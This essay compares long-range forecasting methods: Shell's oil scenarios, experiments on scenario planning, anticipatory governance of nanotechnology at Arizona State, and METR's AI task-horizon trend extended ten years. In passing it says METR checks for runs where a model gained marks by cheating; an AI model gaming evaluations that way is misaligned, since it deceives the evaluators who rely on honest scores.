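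Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, gives a less flattering account in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). He reports that a Shell paper of January 1971 treated an oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975 as inconceivable. In January 1973 the highest price in any scenario was $6.15. A paper that May warned of a threat to the industrialised world, though it described its own assumption as extreme. Jefferson also dates "the rapids", Wack's image for the turbulence in his 1973 scenarios, to a report of October 1974, a year after the shock. Wack may have made the story neater in retrospect, but the May 1973 paper shows that the warning came before the shock.

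Jefferson has a personal stake in the matter too. He says he privately told Shell's chairman to expect oil at $10 to $12 a barrel, but there is only his word for this. He also thinks Wack received credit that belonged to colleagues.

### Did the scenarios pay off?

Shell (2013), in a booklet marking forty years of its scenarios, says that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". Wack makes a similar claim but does not quantify the benefit of the preparation. The clearest change he reports is that Shell, already decentralised, gave its national companies still more freedom because the oil shock would affect each country differently. He also credits the events of October 1973 themselves with convincing any managers who still had doubts. The governments Shell had warned did little before the shock.

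In Jefferson's experience, scenarios influenced Shell mainly by making it less eager to invest heavily. In the mid-1970s he used them to persuade the chemicals planners that an apparent recovery was only customers rebuilding their stocks, and in 1981 he used them to discourage an expansion of refining. Avoiding an unprofitable refinery can save a great deal of money, but nobody can observe how much it would have lost.

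The same programme also contributed to an investment that lost money, when managers acted on a scenario as Wack wanted. One of the 1971 scenarios had coal and nuclear power taking a much larger share of the energy market, and the former head of group planning said that the scenario team's work had "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in both. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled reactor. Shell later concluded that the reactor could not be built profitably, and Gulf bought out Shell's share in 1981.

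The planners' later record was also mixed. Jefferson writes that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland paid too little attention to the growing risks in the Middle East before the Iranian revolution, and prepared too late for the collapse in oil prices that came afterwards. In 1976 Jefferson had a hunch that the Shah of Iran would fall, but only one member of the scenario team supported him. The introduction to Wack's article is more favourable and credits Shell with selling surplus oil in 1981, before prices collapsed, while competitors were stockpiling.

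A history in Harvard Business Review (2013) argues that scenario planning at Shell was never really about predicting the future. That is a fair description, but it means that foreseeing the 1973 oil shock, which made Shell's planners famous, does not prove the method works. Many companies adopted scenario planning afterwards, and by 1981, 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies reported using scenarios. A company that used scenarios and failed would have attracted fewer imitators, and we cannot know how Shell would have fared in 1973 without its scenario team.

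In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) judge that Shell's later scenarios, though perhaps less brilliant than the early ones, had far more impact because senior leaders took ownership of them and Shell redesigned its planning system around them. This judgement comes from one company's history, but it agrees with Wack's complaint that two-thirds of Shell's decision centres had carried on as before.

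### Experiments on confidence and flexibility

Few controlled experiments have tested scenario planning. A literature search in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found three experiments on managerial judgement, all with students. The paper also cites a field study in which companies that used scenarios grew faster and earned more, but this may be because successful companies have more time and money for such exercises.

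In one of the three experiments, published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast quantities such as profit margins or market share and to put a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges, indicating less confidence. The experiment had no control group, so a second look without scenarios might also have widened the ranges. Wider ranges are an improvement only if the original ones were too narrow, as overconfident people's often are. Schoemaker suggested that scenarios use one bias to counter another. People tend to find a detailed story more probable than a bare statement, even though added detail can only make it less probable, and this error may make them less attached to a single forecast.

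Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996, when they had psychology undergraduates forecast such things as world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Students who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group who read none. In the third experiment, published in 2013, Meissner and Wulf found that students who used scenarios were less swayed by how a problem was worded. Those students also thought their decisions were better, but this finding rests on their own ratings.

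Phadnis and colleagues studied professional planners in workshops at three American transport agencies, which wanted advice on investments in roads, railways and ports over 30 years. Experts from business and government recorded their recommendations and their confidence beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, balancing the groups by type of employer. The experts studied and discussed their scenario, then judged the investments again. After hearing how every investment had fared in all the scenarios, they did so a third time.

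Many experts changed their judgements, but their overall confidence stayed about the same. At the first agency, experts changed either their recommendation or their confidence in it in 55 per cent of 343 judgements. At the second, a port, nearly 70 per cent of 285 judgements changed, while average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814.

Experts who were shown a single scenario tended to shift their opinions towards investments that suited it. At the port, when experts changed their view of an investment that their group considered useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 47 per cent of changes overall. Part of this difference may be circular, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful. Still, a 30-year recommendation should not depend on which scenario an expert happened to be given, which is a good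 reason to show people several. Experts who had been certain at the outset changed their views less often, revising only 19 of 52 judgements.

At the third agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of funding each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. They chose the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, 65 per cent of the time before the workshop and 50 per cent afterwards. Support for the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent. This is the best evidence that scenarios encourage people to keep their options open, but none of the workshops had a control group. The experts could also have guessed what the organisers hoped to see, because the questionnaire pointed out which options were more flexible and the workshop included a discussion of which investments would be useful in most scenarios. The researchers measured only opinions on the day, not what the agencies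 later built or whether the flexibility was worth its cost. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, the team's later article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, still called the evidence on executives' judgement "almost nonexistent".

### Vivid stories and inflated probabilities

None of these experiments compared the participants' judgements with what later happened. Philip Tetlock made that comparison with his political experts, in an experiment that Bryan Caplan summarises in Econlib (2006). Tetlock asked the experts to imagine various ways in which Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. Before this exercise, the probabilities they gave to all the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent, as they must. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent.

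Someone might give the break-up of a country a 20 per cent chance, then consider three detailed routes to it and give each 15 per cent. The total is now 45 per cent, although they have learnt nothing new about the country. Scaling the probabilities of all outcomes back to 100 per cent would not correct the balance between them if the vivid outcomes had grown more than the dull ones. Tetlock's experts became less accurate because they raised their probabilities for things that did not happen. The worst affected were open-minded specialists in the subject, who usually forecast best and whom a planner would most want to consult.

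Canada stayed together, however, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to make forecasts about it less accurate. The same exercise might have made oil executives' forecasts more accurate in early 1973. Two topics are too few to show whether scenarios make forecasts worse in general, but they do show that vividness can raise people's probability estimates without any new evidence.

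A later forecasting tournament provides some evidence in favour of scenarios. Some participants received training in scenario development and others in probabilistic reasoning, for less than an hour a year. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls the training a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgement. But the scenario course also taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100 per cent, which Tetlock's earlier experts had failed to do, so the benefit may not have come from the scenarios themselves.

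The case for using scenarios in a ten-year decision therefore rests on how they affect which options people choose. Scenarios can draw managers' attention to a threat and make them reconsider a commitment, and they seem to make flexible plans more attractive. Their effect on confidence varies across studies, and no experiment here shows that writing scenarios alone makes people's forecasts more accurate. Planners who also need probabilities should ask for them separately and check that they add up to 100%.

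## Nanotechnology: anticipatory governance at Arizona State University

Shell's planners studied an existing industry and wrote for managers who could act on what they read. The social scientists who applied scenarios to nanotechnology in the 2000s had neither advantage. Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, had yielded few products that lived up to its promoters' claims, and these researchers wanted scientists and citizens to discuss its effects before the important products existed.

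In 2003 Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which set up a research programme on the societal aspects of nanotechnology and directed the National Science Foundation's large nanoscience centres to address the subject. It also required regular public input and the integration of societal concerns into laboratory research. Arizona State University designed its proposal for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society around these provisions. The foundation had planned to fund one centre at about $13 million but decided to fund two. Guston, who directed the Arizona centre, writes that it received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010 and that a second centre, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, received $5 million. *Nanotechnology, Business, and Anticipatory Governance* (Davies, 2011) reports that the Arizona centre also had a renewed grant of $6.5 million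 by 2011.

With the smaller budget, the centre could not keep all four research themes in its proposal. It dropped environmental health and safety, along with equity and political economy. It kept privacy and security, and human identity and enhancement. Companies were already selling products containing nanomaterials, while the more radical enhancements were distant or imaginary. A version of the equity theme returned within five years, but the centre's first set of scenarios and its largest public event were about human enhancement.

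Guston adopts the view in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) that the three parts of anticipatory governance (foresight, public engagement and integration in the laboratory) cannot be built separately. Citizens need concrete future scenarios to discuss, and social scientists need help from laboratories to write them. Scientists who want to respect public values have to find out what those values are. Guston concludes that the work needs large, long-term grants.

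### Scenes of future products

The centre's NanoFutures project used short "scenes" instead of full scenarios, which usually have a plot and include politics and economics. Each scene described one future product in the style of technical sales literature and left out its effects on society. Selin (2014), who worked on the project, writes in *Negotiating Plausibility* that the scenes were deliberately naive because the researchers wanted readers to decide for themselves what mattered about each device.

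The team collected claims from scientific papers, popular science and science fiction, and turned them into ten descriptions. Selin lists six scenes:

- printed tissues for building new organs
- a brain chip that delivers information while its owner rests
- a system that screens whole populations by sequencing the DNA in sewage
- a device that detects disease before symptoms appear
- a prison without bars, where a radio signal activates a drug inside any prisoner who crosses the boundary
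- a bionic eye with night vision

The researchers then showed the scenes to scientists and engineers at the university and asked whether each device was possible within current understanding, whether the scene captured what was interesting about the technology, whether there was a better way to achieve the same function, and what changes would make the scene more plausible. The scientists also suggested search terms, which colleagues at Georgia Tech ran through 4,700 publications to look for related research. Finally, the scientists worked backwards from the product to the research it would need and estimated a date for each breakthrough.

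Through this process, the team found at least one bad idea. In a scene about adjustable tattoos, magnetic ink slid sideways under the skin to form new designs. An engineer calculated that a magnet strong enough to move the particles would pull them out of the tissue. He then proposed using the same effect for a removable tattoo, which the calculations supported, and the team dropped the original scene.

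The brain chip scene got through review more easily. When scientists objected that nobody was doing the research a scene required, the facilitator would ask whether the device would work if one technical problem were solved. For the chip, the problem was that nobody knew where in the brain memory functions. The group therefore replaced the single chip with a network of chips, which Selin describes as a more robust design that accounted for the uncertainty. The scene went onto a public website, where visitors could debate its ethics, law and economics in a forum or add characters and events in a wiki. They might ask, for example, who would choose the information or whether an employer could require the implant.

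Changing the design made the description easier to defend, but it did not answer the scientific objection. If nobody knows how the brain stores a memory, there is reason to doubt that any number of chips could write one. The facilitator's question also has a more general weakness, which is that scientists can consider one hurdle at a time and assume the others away. If a device needs five independent breakthroughs, each with an even chance of success, they can truthfully say that it would work, even though the chance of all five is about 3 per cent. The vetting could reject a product that conflicted with known physics, but it could not separate likely products from barely possible ones. The scientists' estimated dates might have helped, since someone could later have scored them as forecasts, but Selin does not report any.

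The choice of scientists may also have made the vetting more lenient. A mass mailing and hand-delivered invitations brought in few people, so most participants already knew the centre or had experience of science policy. Selin admits that the process may seem scientifically deficient but reasonably prefers it to the usual practice, in which one researcher predicts what more funding for their own field would do for society. In *On Identifying Plausibility and Deliberative Public Policy*, a commentary on the project, Von Schomberg (2011) adds that good public policy also depends on identifying the social problems that scientists implicitly assume they are solving. A panel can miss these problems if it checks only whether a device would work.

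One senior scientist approved the sewage scene at once, saying "yes, that is exactly how it would work". Health agencies in many countries later tested sewage during the Covid-19 pandemic, but for a virus rather than the residents' own DNA. Even a close match like this is weak evidence about the other five scenes. The website opened in May 2008 to invited groups that included alumni, campaigners, social scientists and holders of nanotechnology grants. Selin wrote her account before anyone had analysed their comments, so it cannot show whether the public found the scenes plausible or learnt anything from them.

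### Citizens and laboratories

In spring 2008 the centre held the National Citizens' Technology Forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement. It followed the model of the Danish consensus conference, in which lay people study a technology, question experts and write joint recommendations. The organisers ran the forum in six places across the United States and gave participants detailed background material, access to experts and a professional facilitator.

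Guston concludes from the forum that high-quality deliberation is possible on a national scale in the United States, and that a representative selection of citizens can reach discerning judgements about a technology while it is still emerging. The first conclusion is well supported, since the event took place, though Guston accepts that concerns about its online sessions and its demands on participants are reasonable. The second is weaker, because the team, Selin writes, did not consider the participants representative of the public at large, and the organisers themselves judged the participants' conclusions discerning. The citizens wrote recommendations for decision makers, but the centre meant the forum as a demonstration. Guston left open who would run another one to influence policy directly.

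For the laboratory work, the centre trained ten doctoral students to carry out twenty studies in North America, Western Europe and East Asia. The students observed and explained what they saw, as social scientists who study laboratories usually do, but they also worked with their hosts to bring social questions into the research. Guston reports that the scientists typically became more aware of the social side of their work, changed some of their laboratory practices and stayed in touch with the students afterwards. He does not say how many laboratories changed or compare them with laboratories that had no visitor, so the size of the effect is unknown.

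The clearest case of a change in research came from a scenario workshop. The centre worked with a laboratory developing a table-top device to scan blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appeared. Guston writes that the workshop led the scientists to change the focus of their research, but he does not say what the new focus was.

In another project, a team met with a laboratory group five times over a semester to discuss whatever ethical concerns came up. The group talked mostly about how it treated its research animals, which were mainly primates. Early evaluations suggested that the meetings had changed the discussion and the members' outlook. The group didn't need a scene about the future to discuss this problem, because it already existed in the laboratory.

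### Nordmann's objection

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thought ethicists should spend far more time on problems of that kind. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised both supporters and opponents of radical human enhancement for debating it as though it were on its way. One of his examples was another Arizona State project, not the NanoFutures scenes. The project's description at first kept some distance from the claims of transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits through technology, but ended by asking whether transhumanism would bring a golden age or an apocalypse.

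Nordmann describes a kind of statement that begins with a possible development, drops the "if" along the way, and ends with a consequence that seems to need attention now. For example, if people could conquer ageing, they would indeed have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann complains that this turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

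His argument about attention can be set out in four steps:

1. Someone describes a remote technical development as possible.
2. People who discuss its consequences start to treat it as likely.
3. Their discussion uses up attention that they could have given to present developments.
4. Ethicists should therefore start from present research and the promises that justify it, and stop debating remote futures as though they were coming.

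The opening step is easy to accept, although Nordmann warns that enthusiasts often assume engineers can build anything that the laws of physics allow.

He supports the second step with examples, including one from the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, at a similar rate of progress they might match natural speech by 2020. A "similar rate" could mean adding the same number of bits each year or multiplying by the same factor, and two measurements cannot show which rule to use. Adding gives about 22 letters a minute by 2020, while multiplying by 20 every four years gives 2,000 letters a minute by 2014, well beyond speech.

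Nordmann also argued that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to communicating thoughts at the speed of speech. By 2023, experimental implants let a few paralysed people communicate at roughly half the speed of conversation. These implants decode attempts to speak rather than thoughts, so his distinction between the two still stands. But taking the extrapolation seriously would have led to a more accurate forecast of speed than dismissing it.

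The second step can also fail when a discussion keeps the "if" explicit. The NanoFutures website told visitors that the scenes were fiction and not predictions, but such a warning may not be enough. Tetlock's experts judged Canada's breakup more likely after imagining ways it could happen, even though they also knew the stories were hypothetical. Scenes written like sales brochures and checked by scientists could easily have a similar effect, but the centre does not seem to have tested for it.

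*Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) addresses the third step, about attention. Nordmann and Rip counted a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports on the ethics of nanotechnology, and thought too much of this work was speculative. For instance, ethicists worried about machines that could read thoughts and mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which was already helping patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter moods and even personalities. Nordmann and Rip do not measure how much of the literature was speculative, or show that its writers would otherwise have studied deep-brain stimulation. The promise of radical change may have drawn some of them to nanotechnology in the first place. The Arizona centre's budget is more direct evidence of a trade-off, since it kept human enhancement and cut environmental health and safety.

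The conclusion in the fourth step depends on how well ethicists can tell in advance which futures are remote. Nordmann approved of how people had approached global warming. They had convinced themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible before planning for it, and the case for acting did not depend on any scientific breakthrough. This rule allows planners to extend a trend once they have examined it, but offers little help with unprecedented developments.

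Artificial intelligence was among the futures Nordmann rejected. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of treating two outcomes as equally probable merely because neither was certain, and of asking people to study "something that remains incredible". But even a modest chance of so large a change would be reason enough to consider it. Governments now plan for advanced AI, so Nordmann's rule would have excluded a subject that turned out to matter a great deal. Still, ethicists writing in 2007 might not have been able to say much of use about the AI systems that later appeared. Critics have since raised an objection similar to Nordmann's against detailed scenarios of accelerating AI.

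Nordmann also objected that questions about a radically improved human being are unintelligible, because people have no standpoint from which to judge a creature so unlike themselves. Even if this is right, it applies only to the most extreme enhancements. People already know enough about prisons and surveillance to judge a prison without bars or police monitoring of sewage.

### The replies

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008, and Nordmann and Rip wrote partly in response to her. She argued that speculation was a distraction from the real issue of how to protect what is most valuable. A severe enough harm can be worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely. Excluding speculative cases would also leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics.

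A harm that would kill 100,000 people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening has an expected toll of 100 deaths, twice that of a harm certain to kill 50. But the order reverses if the chance is really one in a million, and with an unprecedented technology nobody may be able to say which figure is closer. The comparison also leaves out how much good an early discussion would do. If ethicists can do nothing useful about the remote harm for twenty years, it makes sense to work on the certain one first. Nordmann and Rip similarly complain that defenders of speculation count the harm of being unprepared but forget what else people could have done with the time.

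The strongest reason for starting early is therefore that some choices become hard to reverse, as the Collingridge dilemma suggests. Selin concedes that discussing the future can distract from the present, and that people can often discuss toxicity, equity and access more meaningfully as present issues. But she still thinks it is worth deliberating early, while a technology can still be changed. She also suggests that people find it easier to talk about a distant future than about this year's funding disputes.

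Guston argues that foresight builds a capacity to respond and does not predict. The centre wanted people to deliberate about several plausible futures so that they would be better prepared even if none of those futures arrived. This answers the charge that the scenes were bad forecasts, but not the complaint about wasted attention, because people could also build that capacity by practising on present problems, as the laboratory group did when it discussed its primates. To show that imagined futures work better, the centre would have needed to test whether groups trained on them coped better with a real surprise than groups trained on present problems, and Guston reports no such comparison.

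Later writers have looked for a middle position. Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, accepts speculation about future technologies if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he would call it exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. Urueña (2022) distinguishes four modes of anticipation and argues that Nordmann overlooked how varied the practice is. This seems right, since Nordmann himself wanted ethicists to examine the visions behind research that was already funded. Nordmann and Rip also called for reality checks on promises about nanotechnology. The Arizona vetting sessions partly did this, but they tested only whether a device could work, not how likely it was.

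### Molecular manufacturing and the centre's influence

The most dramatic hopes and fears about nanotechnology concerned molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble products atom by atom. Some people feared that self-copying machines would spread out of control. Others expected abundance. Nordmann cites the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which wanted society to prepare for a new kind of economy in case the technology arrived within 20 to 50 years. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about Nordmann's argument, treats this as a typical case of the vanishing "if".

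Nobody has built such a machine, and many nanotechnology researchers doubt that anyone can. Nordmann reported the group's estimate of 20 to 50 years in 2007. Counting from then, the technology is not yet overdue, but a government that had reorganised its economy for it would have gained nothing so far. The Arizona centre invited people connected with the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology to use its website, but none of the six scenes was about molecular manufacturing. The Arizona researchers were therefore more selective about which unprecedented developments they considered than some of the writers Nordmann attacked.

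The centre's effect on policy is hard to find. Guston lists direct contacts with the Environmental Protection Agency, the White House science office and other American agencies, as well as with officials in Flanders, New Zealand, Australia and Japan, but he does not name a law, regulation or funding decision that changed as a result. His closest example is from Phoenix, where two of the centre's researchers and a class of graduate students worked with city planners, writing scenarios of urban development and consulting neighbourhoods for the city's long-term plan. Guston says this gave the city much-needed help but does not say which parts of the plan came from it.

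The evidence of influence on research and teaching is better, though it too comes mostly from the centre. Besides the laboratory that changed direction, Guston describes a programme that helped doctoral students in science and engineering add a dissertation chapter on the societal side of their work. One of these dissertations was about nanomaterials escaping from commercial products, the kind of present problem that Nordmann wanted people to study. By 2010 Guston was worried that the funding programme behind the centre would end before anyone had put the centre's methods into regular use. The centre held its final event in May 2016, with 110 participants according to NISE Net, a network of science museums that had worked with it.

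Researchers have continued to use the centre's ideas since it closed. Kieslich and colleagues drew on anticipatory governance when they asked Europeans to write stories about generative AI and the news. Verma and Williams found that researchers had also applied it to self-driving cars, solar geoengineering and carbon sequestration, but only through one-off public engagement exercises. None of those projects created a complete system of governance, so none tested Guston's claim that the parts have to work together.

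## Measuring AI progress and extending the trend ten years

Nordmann was prepared to plan around a trend once people had examined it, but for most of AI's history no measure of capability lasted long enough to give a trend worth extending. Researchers test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Once the best systems get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated, and researchers write a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted those for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Nobody can forecast benchmark scores for 2035 either, because tests hard enough for that year's AI don't exist yet.

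METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed a way round this in March 2025. It rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, so tasks of three seconds and ten hours fit on one scale. A model's task horizon is the length of task, on this scale, that it completes at a stated success rate, normally 50 per cent. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) calls METR's chart of these horizons the most famous in AI and warns that it might soon be obsolete.

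### From human timings to a horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that gives less weight to a very slow attempt. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking that the task worked.

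An AI model then attempts each task six times. Programs score the attempts automatically, and staff check for runs in which the model gained its marks by cheating. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success on a task of length t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

H is the 50 per cent horizon because the chance of success is one half when t equals H. The parameter β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

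A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish the same tasks several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people therefore predicts success on average but leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an AI.

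METR also wants each task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. For METR, a long task is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals the next fault.

### The series and its three doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It also reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The first four values below come from those estimates, and the last two from later measurements. Anthropic develops the Claude models.

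| Model | Date | 50% task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. At a seven-month doubling time, growth makes up that difference in a little over two months, so the correction matters little over ten years. The choice of tasks had a larger effect, as the earlier move to a new task set had raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half.

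The highest measurements in the series are much less certain. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on which the model often fails, and it had few left. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The lengths of the hardest tasks are also partly guesses, because in January METR had human timings for only five of its 31 long tasks.

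METR gets a doubling time of 196.5 days from the whole series since 2019, which people usually round to seven months. Starting in 2023 gives 130.8 days, or a little over four months. Starting in 2024 gives 89 days, but that estimate is based on the shortest period of data.

Cotra, who works at METR, made a forecast from the series that looked wrong within weeks. In January 2026 the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for faster growth and forecast 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure would be below about 40. Seven weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The result suggested faster growth but did not rule out the old rate, because the old trend implied six to seven hours for that model, which was within the confidence interval of its estimated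 horizon.

Reanalyses of METR's data support the doubling time better than the horizons themselves. METR treats its human timings as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than the timings suggest, and METR would be underestimating the growth.

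Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but it rose steadily with each doubling outside that range. A model therefore needed much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. Part of the rapid growth in time horizons after GPT-4 may have occurred because models were passing through this easier range. That can't explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon had already reached an hour.

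Other evidence that AI progress is accelerating covers a narrow range of skills. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found an acceleration on three measures of capability, but those measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Progress may not have sped up in fields where answers are harder to check.

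In November 2026 METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's index of model capability grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI itself and ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that Anthropic had earlier been catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. This may be the kind of change in a trend's rate that planners have to watch for, but the evidence covers only one company and one year.

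Later estimates use indirect methods to put the horizon above 16 hours. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the relation between index scores and horizons holds beyond the range METR could check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review report, says that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement.

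### Ten years from 16 hours

A planner who starts from a 16-hour horizon and assumes a fixed doubling time of d months gets a horizon of 16 × 2^(120/d) hours after ten years. The table counts 2,000 hours as one work-year.

| Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Horizon after ten years | Time to reach one work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 17 | about 1,200 work-years | 4 years |
| 4 months | 30 | about 8.6 million work-years | 2 years 4 months |
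| 89 days | 41 | about 18 billion work-years | 1 year 8 months |

The last horizon is roughly the work that everyone now employed in the world could do in five years. The choice of doubling time matters far more than any error in the starting point. If the true horizon today were 7 hours or 37 hours instead of 16, a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the seven-month trend would reach any given level about eight months later or earlier. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four multiplies the horizon after ten years by more than 7,000.

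The measure stops working well before the ten years are over. METR defines a task's length by timing a person, and a working life is about 40 work-years. The trend passes that length after a little over seven years at the slowest rate and three at the fastest, and beyond that point no individual could finish a task of that length. METR could time teams instead, but the result would depend on how well each team divided the work, and a job that people can easily divide is not one long task by METR's definition. Timing becomes impractical even sooner. If METR set people a one-year task today and the horizon doubled every four months, the best models' horizon would have grown eightfold by the time the first person finished.

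A planner therefore can't infer from "1,200 work-years" what AI will be able to do in ten years. A system that reached that figure might design a new aircraft alone, or it might be very good at long programming jobs and poor at everything else. But the table shows that anyone who trusts the trend has to expect values far beyond any precedent, even at the slowest of the three rates.

Anyone who distrusts the extended trend has to expect an unprecedented change in the rate of progress. A horizon that stayed at 16 hours for ten years would be the first lasting halt since the series began. A milder slowdown, to one doubling every two years, would give a horizon of about 500 hours, or three months' work, after ten years. Progress has not been that slow at any point in the series so far, though many people would find this outcome easier to believe.

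The trend could plausibly slow down or speed up. Developers could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large part. Shortages of chips or electricity could also slow them down. But AI that helps design its successors could shorten the doubling time further, as the AI 2027 scenario assumes. The OECD's trajectories to 2030 include both a stall and an acceleration.

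### How fast the error grows

Planners can also ask how far extended trends have missed in other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, answered this with a simple model of falling costs. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and that the effect of each shock lasts. If y is the logarithm of the cost, μ the average yearly change and n the shock, then

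y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes, which takes m + 1 years of data, and extends it h years ahead. Two things then go wrong. New shocks accumulate, and if each has variance K², they contribute hK² to the variance of the forecast error. The forecaster's estimate of μ is also slightly off, with a variance of K²/m. Because the forecaster applies the same mistaken rate every year, the resulting error is h times as large, and it contributes h²K²/m. The typical size of the total error is therefore

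K × √(h + h²/m)

With m = 6, the square root is about 1.6 at two years and 5.2 at ten, so the error is roughly three times as large at ten years as at two. A small-sample correction, needed because the forecaster must also estimate K, widens both errors by the same proportion. Because these are errors in a logarithm, each corresponds to a multiplicative factor in the forecast quantity. A forecast that is typically off by a factor of 1.5 after two years will be off by a factor of about 3.6 after ten.

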